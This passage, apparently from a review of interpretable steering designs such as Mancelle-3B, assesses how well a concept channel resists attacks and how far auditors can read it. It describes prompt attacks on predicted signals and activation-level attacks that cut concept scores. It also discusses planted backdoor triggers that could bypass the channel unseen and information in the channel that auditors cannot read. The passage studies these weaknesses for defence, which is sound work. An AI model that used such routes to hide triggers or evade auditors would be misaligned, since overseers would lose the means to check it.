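The operator's control over the channel is adjustable. The strength s runs from 0 to 6 and mixes the operator's signals with the model's own predictions:

signal = (s / 6) × operator's signal + (1 − s / 6) × model's prediction

All the attacks on Mancelle-3B took place at s = 6, where the model's own predictions have no weight. For the trained attacker, the researchers recomputed the signals from each attacked prompt, and they say the added text could therefore influence the channel. But under the formula, the added text could have changed only the signals attached to the prompt, not the ones that steer the reply.

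The experiments therefore show that text rarely overrides a signal that the operator has fixed, but not that the signals are safe when the model predicts them. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the predicted signals, but expect this to require access to the model's internals. That seems optimistic, because the model predicts the signals from text, and users can write whatever text they like.

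Partial control may not help much either. The average concept score was 0.27 without steering, 0.37 at s = 3, 0.57 at s = 4 and 1.31 at s = 6, so most of the effect appears only when the operator's signals have largely replaced the model's own. Repeating the attacks at intermediate strengths would show how much protection remains under partial control.

Even at full strength, the prompt still affects the reply through the decoder's ordinary attention, because otherwise the model couldn't answer the question. A hidden trigger in the prompt could affect the reply in the same way.

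The channel also offers little protection against someone who can change activations directly. Each Mancelle token feeds extra vectors into 14 layers, and an attacker who could set these freely cut the concept score from 1.33 to 0.38. Subtracting a concept's direction from the residual stream removed up to 39% of the score before fluency fell by more than a fifth, which is about average for the methods tested.

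### Can an auditor read the channel?

An auditor can list every unit in Mancelle's channel, which no one can do for the possible conditions in a prompt, but the list doesn't show whether the units' descriptions are accurate. To steer towards a new concept, the researchers scored each of the 844 units by comparing its description with a one-sentence description of the concept. They then compared these scores with a target fitted to real text, which measures how much more active each unit is when a text contains the concept. The cosine similarity was only 0.03, about what two random lists of that length would typically have, so the descriptions were hardly better than chance. A correction learned from other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41.

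A unit's name is therefore a poor guide to when the unit is active, and it may not describe what the unit does. Yet steering with the uncorrected scores worked almost as well as steering with the corrected ones (1.10 against 1.14), though the text was less fluent. The similarity covers all 844 units, but the steering signal uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. So the names can be good enough for picking a few units that push the model towards a topic, even if they don't predict what most of the others do.

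Neither figure comes from testing units individually. The prediction test that Barez and colleagues propose would suit this well. Researchers would turn on one unit at a time and check whether people predict the change in the reply better from the unit's real name than from a shuffled one.

Written descriptions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Describing a concept as something to avoid made the model express it more strongly, probably because the description still resembled units related to it. Reversing the signs of the steering signal did suppress the concept. The fault is therefore in the translation from sentences to units, but an operator who relied on the sentence would still be badly misled.

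The signals can also carry very specific information. An older version of Mancelle-3B scored 92% on MMLU when it received signals computed from the correct answers. Castillo and colleagues point out that this leaks the answer. A useful test would be to show a person only the names of those units and see whether they could also work out the answer. If they couldn't, the model is using information in the channel that an auditor can't read.

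The predicted signals might still help expose a trigger. If someone planted Gaperon's Latin phrase in Mancelle's training text, the model might predict units related to French as soon as it read the phrase, and an auditor could see those units before the reply began. But the decoder might learn the switch directly from the text and leave no sign of it in the channel. The Mancelle experiments didn't include planted triggers.

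The company Guide Labs instead puts named concepts near the model's output. Its *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design in which each logit is a sum of contributions from concepts. A concept with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 for some word adds 1.5 to that word's logit. The company's *Steerling-8B* reports that these concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions, so up to 16% comes from elsewhere. The figures and design claims are the company's own. Even an exact sum would explain only the last step, because it would show which concepts favoured a word but not which part of the prompt activated them.

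The largest model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the designs work in frontier models. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI used a more general version of another idea, training models to rank their instructions, in GPT-4o mini. Developers could try ASIDE or Li's blocks on a model they already have. Mancelle would take much more work, since they would have to choose the units, label the training text and pretrain a new model from scratch.
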